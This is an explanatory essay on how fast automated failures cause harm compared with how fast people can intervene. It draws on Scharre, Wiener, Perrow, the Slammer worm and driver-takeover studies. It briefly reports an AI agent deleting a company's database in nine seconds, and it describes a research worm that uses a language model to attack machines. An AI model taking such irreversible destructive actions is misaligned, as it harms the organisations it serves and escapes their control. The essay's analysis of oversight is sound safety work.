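# How fast automated systems do harm and how fast people can respond

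## Two durations that decide whether people can intervene

A trading program that sends wrong orders can run up a ruinous loss in seconds, while a supply-planning program that orders the wrong quantities may run for weeks before anyone runs short of anything. Whether people can step in before the damage becomes serious depends on both how long the harm takes to build up and how long people take to respond. Engineers, accident researchers and military analysts have described this problem, usually under different names and often without quantifying it.

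In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, Scharre (2016) calls a system autonomous if it performs a task on its own once someone has activated it. This includes toasters and thermostats. That broad definition suits the subject because even a very simple machine can act faster than its owner can respond.

### The margin

Both durations start at the *onset*, when the system takes its first wrong action. People often don't notice the onset, and they may be able to date it only afterwards, from logs.

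*Time-to-harm*, written T_h, runs from onset until the damage passes a stated tolerable level or until nobody can undo it any longer, whichever comes first. The stated level is the *tolerable loss*, which someone has to choose in advance. *Response latency*, written T_r, runs from onset until a human intervention takes effect. It includes noticing the problem, working out what is wrong, deciding what to do, doing it, and waiting for the action to work. The *margin* is the difference between the two:

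M = T_h − T_r

If the margin is positive, people arrive in time to keep the damage within the tolerable loss. Competence can't make up for a negative margin, because they arrive too late to use it. Both durations vary from one failure to the next, so an operator ultimately wants the probability of arriving too late, but single numbers are enough to show how the definition works.

Suppose a faulty program loses $100,000 a second and its operators need two minutes to shut it down (the figures are invented). For a firm with a tolerable loss of $1 million, T_h is 10 seconds and the margin is minus 110 seconds. For a larger firm that could absorb $30 million, the same program would have a T_h of 300 seconds and a margin of plus 180 seconds. In both cases the program loses $12 million before it stops. Real losses rarely grow this steadily, but the margin still depends on the tolerable loss. A margin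 means very little unless the tolerable loss is given with it, and anyone can make a margin look comfortable by choosing a generous limit after the fact. It also matters whose loss the limit refers to, because a loss that the operator can absorb may ruin a customer.

Scharre uses a related measure called damage potential, which is the damage a system could do, if it failed, before a human operator could take corrective action. In the invented example, this is the $12 million. If the damage is of a kind that people can reverse, the margin is negative whenever the damage potential exceeds the tolerable loss, so the two measures agree on whether people can respond in time. Damage potential also shows how much damage a late response would allow, while the margin shows how many seconds late it would be. Scharre also points out that identical systems are likely to share a software flaw, so a military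 has to consider that all its weapons of one type could fail at once. If a hundred copies each lose money at the same steady rate, they reach a shared loss limit a hundred times sooner than one copy would, while their operators' response time stays the same.

Stopping a system prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones, and some of those keep causing damage. A lorry loaded with the wrong goods, for example, keeps driving after the planning software is shut down. Response latency therefore runs until the intervention takes effect, not just until someone presses the button. When nobody can reverse an action, time-to-harm ends at the point of no return, which may come well before any damage is visible. A planner who cancels a mistaken order before the ship sails may lose almost nothing. A day later she owns the cargo, though the mistake won't show in her warehouse for another month.

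Harm can therefore occur even when the margin is positive. Scharre acknowledges that the operator may learn that a system is failing only after it has failed, and cannot necessarily prevent the failure. The operator can still limit how far the failure goes.

### In the loop, on the loop, and limits that need nobody

How much the margin matters depends on whether the machine waits for people. With a *human in the loop*, the system performs a step and then stops until a person approves the next one. A slow reviewer delays the work but adds no damage, except in settings such as missile defence, where delay is itself the danger. A fault can do at most one step's damage between approvals. If a single step can exceed the tolerable loss, people's only chance to prevent that loss is to refuse approval before onset. Scharre adds that the reviewer needs enough information to judge the action, because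 approval given as a formality provides no protection.

With a *human on the loop*, the system keeps acting while a person watches and may stop it, so harm can grow while the person thinks. Scharre's example is a self-driving car with a steering wheel and a brake. At highway speed in dense traffic, with an inattentive person in the seat, he calls the wheel "merely the illusion of control". In a slow car with an attentive supervisor, the same wheel might add real safety because the person has a larger margin of time in which to respond.

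For this reason, it matters whether a definition of on-the-loop oversight includes time. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on military AI, quotes a definition that covers any weapon that selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), is stricter. It defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That is close to requiring a positive margin against a tolerable loss, although the definition depends on what the designers intended and does not quantify "unacceptable".

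Americans for Responsible Innovation's policy report *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) goes further and argues that on-the-loop oversight collapses under realistic operational conditions. It argues that automation bias (people's tendency to trust what a machine tells them), short decision times and the mismatch between machine speed and human thought together turn supervision into rubber-stamping. This may well be right for fast weapons, but it would be too sweeping as a claim about human supervision in general, since Scharre's slow car also has a human on the loop. The size of the speed mismatch varies and has to be estimated for each system.

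Scharre's remaining category is the human *out* of the loop, where nobody can observe the system and correct it in time. A thermostat in an empty house runs this way until the owner comes home and sees what it did. The same thermostat counts as supervised while the owner is watching it from a phone and can adjust it. So the category, like the margin, depends on the setting as well as the system, and can change without anyone altering the machine.

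Cowen and Williams (2021) define these terms differently in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* They reserve "in the loop" for a user who has complete control to start or stop the automation, and "on the loop" for one who controls only its planning. They would therefore describe a person with a stop button as in the loop, whereas Scharre would describe that person as on the loop. Scharre's division is more useful for questions of timing because it depends on whether the machine waits for a person.

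In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) model the person as an oracle, a device from the theory of computation that a machine consults at certain steps. They call it "trivial monitoring" when the person can only let the process run or halt it. Such a person has no influence on what the machine computes, though they grant that the power to halt it is still a crucial safety role. The oracle answers instantly, so the model leaves out the time a person takes to respond. Human slowness appears only later, in a list of the ways oversight fails. The list classes "insufficient reaction time" and "delayed notification" as failures of process and workflow, and fatigue and bias as failures of the human. That classification seems right, because if a job allows four seconds for a judgement that takes forty, the fault lies with whoever designed the job.

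Two other devices work without a human decision at the critical moment. A *hard limit* is a bound on a system's actions that people set beforehand and a machine enforces, such as a cap on the size of an order. If the cap keeps the total damage below the tolerable loss, people can take as long as they need to respond. Some limits are physical, such as the amount of ammunition a weapon carries and its geographic reach, which Scharre lists among the factors that determine its damage potential. The Pentagon's directive combines a limit with a fallback. Before certain autonomous weapons enter development, reviewers must verify that the design keeps engagements within a timeframe and area that match the operators' intentions, and that a weapon unable to do so will end the engagement or obtain further operator input.

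*Automatic protection* is a separate mechanism that halts or disconnects a system when some measured value passes a set point, like the cut-out that switches off a kettle when it boils dry. It replaces the human response latency with a much shorter mechanical one. Both devices let people make their judgement earlier and more calmly, when they choose the limit or the set point. But both catch only the failures their designers thought to measure. A cap on order size, for example, lets through a long series of small orders in the wrong direction.

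### Wiener on machines that outpace judgement

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, set out this worry in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued against a reassuring belief of the time, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore interfere with it at any moment.

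Wiener conceded in his reply that people may, in principle, eventually understand anything a machine does. But he argued that nothing guarantees they will understand it in less time than the machine needs to act, so their criticism may come long after it has stopped being relevant. His evidence was the checkers-playing programs of the day, which learned from their own games and could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. These programs supported his point that a programmer can lose track of how a machine reaches its moves. They did not show that anyone had failed to stop a machine in time, and Wiener relied on illustrations for that part of the argument.

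The delay comes at a different point in each illustration. A driver may see an obstacle but hit it before he can react and stop the car. The sorcerer's apprentice, who has enchanted a broom to carry water, knows that something is wrong, but he might drown if he had to search his master's library for the counter-spell. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output can easily stop the machines, but he learns six months too late that he should have, and the stock of unsaleable bottles may bankrupt him.

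A machine does not have to be fast for the margin to be negative. In the factory, bottles come off the line at an ordinary pace, but the news that nobody is buying them arrives slowly. Wiener explained this by pointing out that human action depends on feedback. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about his body's position. Similarly, when a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

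Wiener wrote that if an action is so "fast and irrevocable" that people cannot intervene before it is complete, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they really want. He did not propose a quicker operator or a limit on the machine. His remedy demands a great deal of foresight, and his own factory example shows how a sensible-sounding purpose goes wrong. He offered no way to measure either duration.

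### Perrow's tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems will eventually have accidents, however careful people are, because they have two properties. One is interactive complexity, which lets small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. The other is *tight coupling*, which lets the combined failure spread before anyone can contain it. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia article on the theory, lists the features of coupling as follows.

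| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Processing cannot wait | Processing can wait |
| Sequence | Steps have one fixed order | The order can change |
| Method | One way to reach the goal | Alternative ways exist |
| Supplies, equipment, staff | Little slack | Some slack |
| Buffers and redundancy | Only what designers built in | Also whatever happens to be at hand |
| Substitutes | Few, and designed in | Found as the need arises |

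Tight coupling mostly shortens time-to-harm, while complexity mostly lengthens the response because operators cannot tell what is happening. At Three Mile Island, the instruments gave correct but misleading indications, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Over half the core melted, and Perrow credits the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with saving the rest. His example of tight coupling without complexity is a dam, where engineers may understand exactly what is failing and still be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to retract a mistaken decision.

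The properties may not be independent. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper critical of the theory, describes them as related dimensions. If so, a change that makes harm spread faster may also make the failure harder to diagnose, which would shrink the margin by reducing the time people have to intervene and increasing the time they need.

A more basic objection is that Perrow never measured coupling. His chart places nuclear plants, dams, universities and some twenty other kinds of system along an axis from loose to tight, but the axis has no units and he positioned each system by judgement. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues more broadly that the theory's concepts are ill-defined, which leaves serious ambiguity about what it covers, and that it is of very limited use for policy. Ill-defined concepts are also hard to measure. Because Perrow gives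 each type of system a single rating, his chart omits differences in warning time between dams, even though his own cases include them. He reports that there was no warning before the disaster at the Vaiont dam in Italy, which by his count killed 3,000 people, whereas people had a few hours' warning at the Teton dam in the United States and only a few died. Where people lived no doubt also affected the death tolls.

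The margin can express those hours, but it can't replace Perrow's concept. Readers of Perrow differ on how much of coupling is about time. A US health agency's summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), describes tightly coupled processes as intrinsically time-dependent. Perrow's own definition, which the essay *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes from his book, is wider: "no slack or buffer or give between two items". Only the first row of the table is directly about time. Spare stock, a flexible sequence or a substitute supplier may lengthen time-to-harm and so add hours to the margin, but you can't tell from the margin where those hours came from. Two factories might each have a margin of six hours, one because it holds spare parts and the other because its night shift is unusually alert. A night-shift strike would wipe out the second factory's margin but might leave the first one's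 almost intact.

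## How quickly failures do damage

Time-to-harm (T_h) depends on how damage grows after onset. If L(t) is the total loss at time t and L* is the tolerable loss, T_h is when L(t) reaches L* or the damage becomes irreversible, whichever comes first. For the same tolerable loss, people can have a week to respond or no time at all, depending on the shape of the loss curve.

### Five shapes of loss

The simplest shape is steady accumulation, where loss builds up at a constant rate r:

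L(t) = rt, so T_h = L*/r

If a hypothetical program loses $100,000 every second, an owner who can tolerate ten times the loss has ten times as long to respond.

Loss spreads exponentially when existing damage causes new damage in proportion to its size, as with an infection. If it starts at L0 and grows at rate k:

L(t) = L0·e^(kt), so T_h = ln(L*/L0)/k

Such a loss doubles every ln(2)/k. Multiplying L* by ten adds only ln(10)/k to T_h, or about 3.3 doubling times, however long T_h was before. A loss that starts at $1,000 and doubles every minute reaches $1 million in about ten minutes and $10 million a little over three minutes later. Being able to absorb a much larger loss therefore adds very little time when losses grow exponentially, while halving the growth rate doubles T_h.

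In a threshold collapse, almost nothing is lost until the system crosses some limit, and then nearly everything goes at once. The limit may be physical, like the voltage a power grid can tolerate (the Iberian blackout of 2025), or financial, like a firm's capital (which the broker Knight Capital nearly exhausted in 2012). Here the quantity that matters is the strain on the system. If the strain starts at x0 and rises at a steady rate v towards a limit x_c:

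T_h = (x_c − x0)/v

The formula no longer contains L*. An owner who would accept losing 5% has as much time as one who would accept losing 50%, because the loss jumps past both levels at the same moment. The loss also comes without warning, so anyone hoping to step in has to watch the strain.

If a single irreversible command does more damage than L*, T_h is the duration of that command, as when an AI agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds. Whether a command is irreversible often depends on other safeguards, especially backups. FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2024, updated November 2025), an advisory on the Akira ransomware group, describes a program that encrypts a victim's files and deletes the backup copies that Windows keeps. A victim with no other backup can't undo the encryption without the attackers' key.

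Hidden accumulation is damage that grows before anything observable changes. The loss may follow any of the curves above, and the formula for T_h is the same. But if the first visible sign appears at time t_v, people have only T_h − t_v left to respond. For a steady loss, that is L*/r − t_v. Wiener's bottle factory had a steady loss and a t_v of six months. Computer intrusions can stay hidden even longer. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) recounts a study in which Bilge and Dumitras searched records from 11 million machines and found 18 software flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. Those attacks lasted 312 days on average and 30 months at the longest.

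### The Slammer worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine across a network. Slammer, also called Sapphire, started spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. They counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, which they regard as a lower bound because faults in the worm's random-number generator kept some copies from ever contacting the addresses they were monitoring.

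Taking L0 as one machine and L* as 75,000, with k = ln(2)/8.5 ≈ 0.0815 per second, the exponential formula gives:

T_h = ln(75,000)/0.0815 ≈ 138 seconds

That is a little over 16 doublings. If the tolerable loss were 7,500 machines, T_h would be 109 seconds, and if it were 750, T_h would be 81 seconds. The uncertainty in the total hardly matters, because twice as many vulnerable machines would add only one doubling.

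The error bar on the doubling time understates its uncertainty. Moore and colleagues equate the doubling time with each copy infecting seven new machines a minute. Sixty seconds divided by seven is 8.6 seconds, the average wait until a copy's next infection. But new copies start infecting others at once, so a rate of seven a minute implies a doubling time of ln(2)/7 minutes, or 5.9 seconds. At that pace the worm would reach 75,000 machines in 96 seconds.

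Slammer's probe rate gives another check on the doubling time. For a worm that picks addresses at random, k = sN/2^32, where s is the number of addresses each copy probes per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible addresses. Early on, Slammer's copies averaged about 4,000 probes a second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, that gives a doubling time of 9.9 seconds, or less if more machines were vulnerable. A doubling time of six to ten seconds is therefore defensible. That puts T_h between about a minute and a half and just under three minutes, a difference too small to have helped any administrator.

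The real worm took longer, infecting over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. One reason is that a worm that probes at random wastes more and more of its effort on machines it already holds. If i is the infected share, growth follows the logistic equation:

di/dt = k·i(1 − i)

The logistic curve is almost exactly exponential while i is small and flattens as i approaches 1. This flattening explains only a small part of the delay, since with an 8.5-second doubling time the curve still reaches 90% in about 165 seconds.

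Bandwidth probably accounts for most of the rest. Slammer's copies filled the network links they shared and competed for the remaining capacity, and some networks shut down under the load. After about three minutes, total probing levelled off at about 55 million addresses a second, or roughly 730 for each of the 75,000 copies, less than a fifth of the early average. Ten minutes is also an upper bound, because the researchers' monitors could not show when individual machines were infected in the first few minutes.

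Within an hour, many sites were blocking the Slammer worm's traffic. That is quick by human standards, but even the earliest filters came long after Slammer had infected nearly every machine it could. The filters could still shorten the disruption by reducing the worm's traffic. Slammer carried no destructive code, and the harm came from this traffic, which cut off whole sites and contributed to cancelled flights and cash-machine failures. People had also had about six months before the outbreak to install Microsoft's patch.

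*Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a journal article by the same researchers, reports that many routers and switches crashed under the load, probably because they ran out of memory or processing power. These crashes added another loss curve, threshold collapse, to the worm's exponential spread. The article also points out that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped probing once it had infected everything, then lain dormant on more than 75,000 machines. Identifying such an attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found.

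### How fast containment has to be

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) used simulations to study how quickly a defence must react to contain a worm. The simulations were based on Code Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 machines in July 2001. Each simulated copy probed ten random addresses a second. The defence learned of each infection after a fixed reaction time, then used either blacklisting, which blocked all traffic from the infected machine, or content filtering, which blocked any message containing the worm's code, whichever machine sent it. The researchers called a defence completely effective if, with 95% certainty, it held infection to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

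Blacklisting had to react within 20 minutes, and content filtering within two hours. The first figure follows from the formula for k. With ten probes a second and 360,000 vulnerable machines, each copy of the worm infects an average of one new machine every 20 minutes. If the defence blocks each infected machine sooner than that, the typical copy never infects another and the outbreak dies out. Blacklisting has to block every infected machine separately. Filtering can react more slowly because one sample of the worm's code is enough to block every copy, as long as the code doesn't change as the worm spreads. Raising the infection limit from 1% to 50% only extended the filter's deadline from two hours to four.

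Faster worms left much less time to respond. At 100 probes a second, holding infection to 10% required blacklisting within 3 minutes or filtering within 18. At 1,000 probes a second, even filtering had to start within 2 minutes. Slammer had fewer machines to infect but probed far faster, and its k corresponds to about 830 probes a second in these simulations. Holding it to 10% would therefore have required filtering within roughly two minutes, close to the 109 seconds calculated from its doubling time.

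These times depend on several assumptions. A few lucky hits at the start can put a worm well ahead of the average. After four hours, the simulated worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but 80% at the 95th percentile. The researchers used the 95th percentile throughout because a defence built for the average outbreak would regularly fail. The simulated worm also spread faster than the real Code Red. Its settings imply a doubling time of about 14 minutes, while the Slammer report gives 37 minutes for Code Red, so defenders would have had more than twice as long against the real worm.

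The largest assumption is that every machine on the internet takes part in the defence. Without it, filters at 75% of customer networks with a two-hour reaction time still let the worm infect over a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infection below 5%, because so much traffic passes through them. But against a worm probing 100 addresses a second, even the 100 largest providers could not keep infection below 18%, although they covered 99.7% of the routes between networks. Reacting in under a second made no difference, because the worm kept spreading along the remaining 0.3%. Beyond a certain point, a faster response helps only if it also reaches more of the system.

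### What sets the rate

Apart from sudden collapses, the speed at which loss grows is roughly the product of three quantities:

dL/dt = n · a · d

Damage accumulates at a steady rate r = nad if the number of copies at work (n), the number of actions each copy takes per second (a) and the average damage per action (d) all stay constant. If each loss adds more copies, n grows along with the damage, and the loss grows exponentially.

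The Slammer and Code Red worms both picked their targets at random, but Slammer spread about a hundred times faster, mainly because its copies could probe new addresses faster. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, so its copies spent most of their time waiting. Slammer needed no reply and fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, against about 4,000 bytes for Code Red. Its copies could send as fast as their network connections allowed, and the fastest that researchers observed sent 26,000 probes a second.

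Parallel copies multiply whatever a single copy does, as in Scharre's case of a flaw shared by every weapon of one type. A single action can also affect a very large number of people. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm identified in November 2025 that spread through npm, a public library of software packages that other programs build on. The security firm Datadog counted 796 compromised packages, which together had more than 20 million weekly downloads. The download figure doesn't measure infections or speed, but it shows how far one bad change to a popular package can travel without further action by the attacker.

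Feedback can also slow the harm. Slammer's traffic congested the links that its own copies needed to spread, so its growth fell below the logistic curve. But such slowing doesn't necessarily help anyone, since the congestion was also most of the damage Slammer did.

### Attack speeds in 2025 and 2026

The worm papers are more than twenty years old, and their numbers are more dated than their method. Recent measurements cover different intervals, which are easy to confuse.

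One of these is the time from a software flaw's disclosure to its first use by attackers. This comes before onset and is the time defenders have to install a patch. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), using a dataset called the Zero Day Clock, reports a median of 771 days for 2018 and zero for 2025–2026, with same-day attacks counted as zero. The data cover only flaws that attackers used, so the median does not mean that attackers exploit every new flaw on the day it becomes public. Recent years probably also look faster than they are, because the data cannot yet include flaws that attackers will first use later.

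Some cases can also take much longer than the median. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* cites work by Householder and colleagues on 3,164 flaws for which someone had published attack code. The median time to publication was 2 days, but the mean was 91 days. The dates of first attacks are often missing, or known only to the month or quarter.

The time from break-in to data theft is a closer measure of how quickly an attack does harm, because stolen data can't be taken back. The FBI and CISA report that in some incidents the Akira group copied out a victim's data just over two hours after first gaining access. These were among the fastest cases they observed, and the attackers were people using widely available tools.

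AI can make a worm more adaptable without making it faster. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine, and released it 15 times in an isolated network of 33 machines. It took about five days to reach half the network, and after seven days it had copied itself to 20.4 machines on average. The researchers attribute this pace to the hundreds of model calls each target required, and expect the worm to spread faster as models and hardware improve.

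The number of infected machines in these tests grew roughly linearly at first, even though every new copy of the worm could attack other machines. But in a network of 33 machines, that number can double only five times, so the result is a poor guide to how the worm would spread in a larger network. The test conditions also made spreading easier, because every machine had at least one planted weakness and could connect to every other, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall.

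## How long people take to notice, understand and act

Response latency (T_r) has five parts. Someone has to detect that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do and act, and then the action needs time to work:

T_r = t_detect + t_diagnose + t_decide + t_act + t_effect

Any of the five stages can take the longest. A driver may take longer to get her hands back on the wheel than to understand why she needs to, while a control-room crew may spend two hours diagnosing a leak and then stop it by closing one valve. Researchers have mostly timed whole responses, so the figures for single stages are rougher than those for the total.

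### The five stages

People notice a signal fastest when they are waiting for it. Someone watching for a light with a finger on a button presses the button about 0.2 seconds after the light appears. When people aren't expecting a signal, there is no limit to how long they can take to notice it. For example, attackers exploited some software flaws for months before anyone disclosed them.

Diagnosis takes almost no time if a signal has only one meaning. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which drivers had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign. They took 0.87 seconds on average, which leaves perhaps half a second for recognising the sign and deciding to obey it. At Three Mile Island, diagnosis took about two hours. A wrong diagnosis also wastes the time operators spend acting on it and waiting to see what happens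 before they start again. If each attempt takes c minutes and has a chance p of being right, finding the right answer takes c/p minutes on average. With ten-minute attempts and a one-in-four chance, the average is 40 minutes, and nearly one crew in four would still be searching after 50. This calculation is optimistic because it leaves out any harm done by the failed attempts.

Choosing between known options is fast too. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick found that the time people need to pick one of n equally likely responses grows with log2(n + 1). Each unit of that logarithm typically adds about 0.15 seconds, so going from one option to seven adds only about 0.3 seconds. Decisions are often slow because information is missing, or because stopping is expensive and someone senior has to agree to it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after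 its second fatal crash, and more than four months after the first.

Even a simple hand movement can take longer than the thinking that precedes it. In an earlier experiment, Zhang's team found that drivers spent more time moving their arms from another task to the controls than perceiving and processing the request to take over. Acting can take tens of minutes if it has to happen at many sites, as when network administrators filtered out Slammer.

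After people act, the action takes time to have an effect. A car travelling at 130 km/h needs about 4.5 seconds to stop under hard braking (8 m/s²). At Three Mile Island, the operators closed the leaking valve about 2 hours and 20 minutes into the accident, but they didn't restore steady cooling until almost 16 hours after the accident began.

### Why rare failures take longer

The short response times come from people who expect something to happen. Operators of reliable automation mostly don't, and in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this makes them slower. Strauch (2017) summarizes her argument and counts 1,800 scholarly works that had cited the paper by late 2016.

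Bainbridge observed that designers cannot foresee everything. They automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to a person, including every failure they didn't anticipate. As the automation improves, the person has less to do, but the remaining interventions are the hardest and come at the worst moments.

People become worse at detecting problems after about half an hour of watching a display. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to watch for the alarm failing. Diagnosis is also harder for a person who has only been watching, because they lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Human-factors researchers now call this picture *situation awareness*: knowing what the system is doing, what that means and what it will do next. Bainbridge wrote that an operator without it can act quickly only on minimal information "until he has had time to check and think about it". As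 an indication of how long that takes, she noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

The decision is harder because designers often hand a judgement to a computer when human judgement isn't good enough, so the person monitoring the computer has no sound basis for overruling it. Skills also fade without use, so "a formerly experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one". Bainbridge argued mainly from other people's research and did not estimate how much time each effect adds. At least one experiment supports her on detection. Wickens and Kessel, whom Strauch cites, found that people controlling a system by hand noticed its failures better than people monitoring an automated one.

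Even an attentive operator responds more slowly when real faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours and its alarm also goes off by mistake once in 100 hours (invented figures). Only about one alarm in a hundred is then genuine. An operator who shut the plant down at every alarm would do so unnecessarily a hundred times for each real fault, so it makes sense to check first, but checking delays the response to the real fault. If engineers make the plant ten times more reliable and leave the alarm unchanged, only about one alarm in a thousand will be genuine, and the case for checking first gets stronger. Someone who approves an AI agent's requests all day is under similar pressure, except that the easy habit there is to say yes.

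People may also look for the fault in the wrong place. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues in which three-member teams took photographs from a simulated drone. In some trials, one member, a confederate of the researchers playing an intelligent machine, made scripted mistakes. In others, part of the display failed. The teams worked around the broken display by passing each other the missing information. When the supposed machine made mistakes, they kept repeating their requests, and in many cases gave up and moved on without the photograph. Some participants thought they must be at fault, because the machine ought to know the task better than they did.

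### Taking over a car

Driving provides unusually good measurements because researchers can stage the same emergency for many people in a simulator. They measure *takeover time*, which starts when the car signals the driver to take over or, if it gives no signal, when a critical event occurs on the road. It ends when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button.

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 of these studies, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times from different experimental conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures the spread between conditions, so it doesn't show how much individual drivers differ. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

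Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time to do so. In studies that compared a large time budget with a small one, the average takeover took 1.35 seconds longer with the large budget. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found mean takeover times of 1.14 seconds for a budget of three seconds and 3.04 seconds for a budget of seven. Drivers with the larger budget therefore used 1.9 of the four extra seconds to take over and had only about 2.1 seconds more to spare. These figures come from different experiments, so the relationship is approximate, but they do mean that response time depends partly on how soon harm would occur, or at least on how soon the driver thinks it would. Drivers who aren't in a hurry check their mirrors and settle into their seat before taking over.

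Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate the influences. Its baseline is an urgent takeover with an audible request, in a car that doesn't require the driver to watch the road. The driver is doing a visual task without holding a device and has no other road users to consider. Each row of the table changes one thing from this baseline.

| Change from the baseline | Mean takeover time predicted by the model |
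|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Driver holds a device, such as a phone | 2.71 s |
| Request makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Request also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| Car requires the driver to watch the road | 1.62 s |

The model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so the effects multiply. A driver who is holding a phone in traffic would need 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20, or about 3.25 seconds, to take over. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers compensate by being more cautious.

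People took over about a second faster the second time than the first. Most of the experiments tested the same people under several conditions, so the pooled average probably understates how long drivers take to respond to their first takeover request. It also leaves out anyone who didn't respond. Takeover time covers only part of response latency. It usually starts with an alert, which may come well after onset, and ends when the driver first touches the controls, before the car has slowed down. On the other hand, nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers may feel too little danger to hurry, and this may make the average too high.

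Crashes depend mainly on the slowest drivers. Zhang and colleagues found that response times varied more in conditions where the average was longer (a correlation of 0.82), but they warn against using their data to set a safe time budget, because an accident may come from a driver who has fallen asleep. For such cases, safety engineers use time-reliability curves, which show the share of people who still haven't responded after a given time.

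A driver can also be awake, look straight at the danger and still hit it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, run by researchers who all worked for Volvo Cars. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. With so few drivers, the true rate could plausibly be between 19% and 39%.

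Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectations. The drivers saw the object (detection) but didn't understand in time that they had to act (diagnosis). A camera that checks where drivers are looking would not have flagged any of them.

### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

International rules for one type of automated driving avoid relying on the driver to react quickly. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that have a barrier between opposing traffic and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Drivers may do other things until the car issues a "transition demand" for them to take over.

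The car must keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over. It turns off any entertainment on its own displays and must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. This stops the car, with its hazard lights on, in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane. The braking should normally not exceed 4 m/s².

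At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. A car that keeps its speed until the manoeuvre begins therefore stops about 19 seconds and 520 metres after signalling for help.

Ten seconds is nearly four times the average takeover time in Zhang's data. It is a minimum, so manufacturers may set a longer wait. If a handover is foreseeable, for example at a motorway exit, the car must request it early enough to be able to stop before getting there.

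The rules allow even more time for a driver who has dozed off. The car may rely on signs that the driver is awake, such as blinking or head movements, that are up to 30 seconds old. It must then warn the driver and, after 15 more seconds, issue the transition demand. With the ten seconds after that, up to 55 seconds can pass before the car has to consider stopping, and at full speed it could travel two kilometres in that time. This is acceptable only because the car can still drive, and it must also make emergency manoeuvres by itself if a collision is imminent.

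The arrangement is weakest when the automation itself fails. After a severe failure, the car may start the stopping manoeuvre immediately, but the regulation allows for the possibility that it can no longer meet the other requirements. The ten seconds begin only when the car issues a demand, so if it misreads the road without detecting the error, the driver gets no warning.

Driver-assistance systems, which the driver must supervise, come under different rules. United Nations Regulation No. 171 keeps the driver responsible for driving, so the driver has to notice any failures the car doesn't detect. The drivers on Volvo's test track were supervising in this way.

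### The four-second assumption in the Boeing 737 MAX

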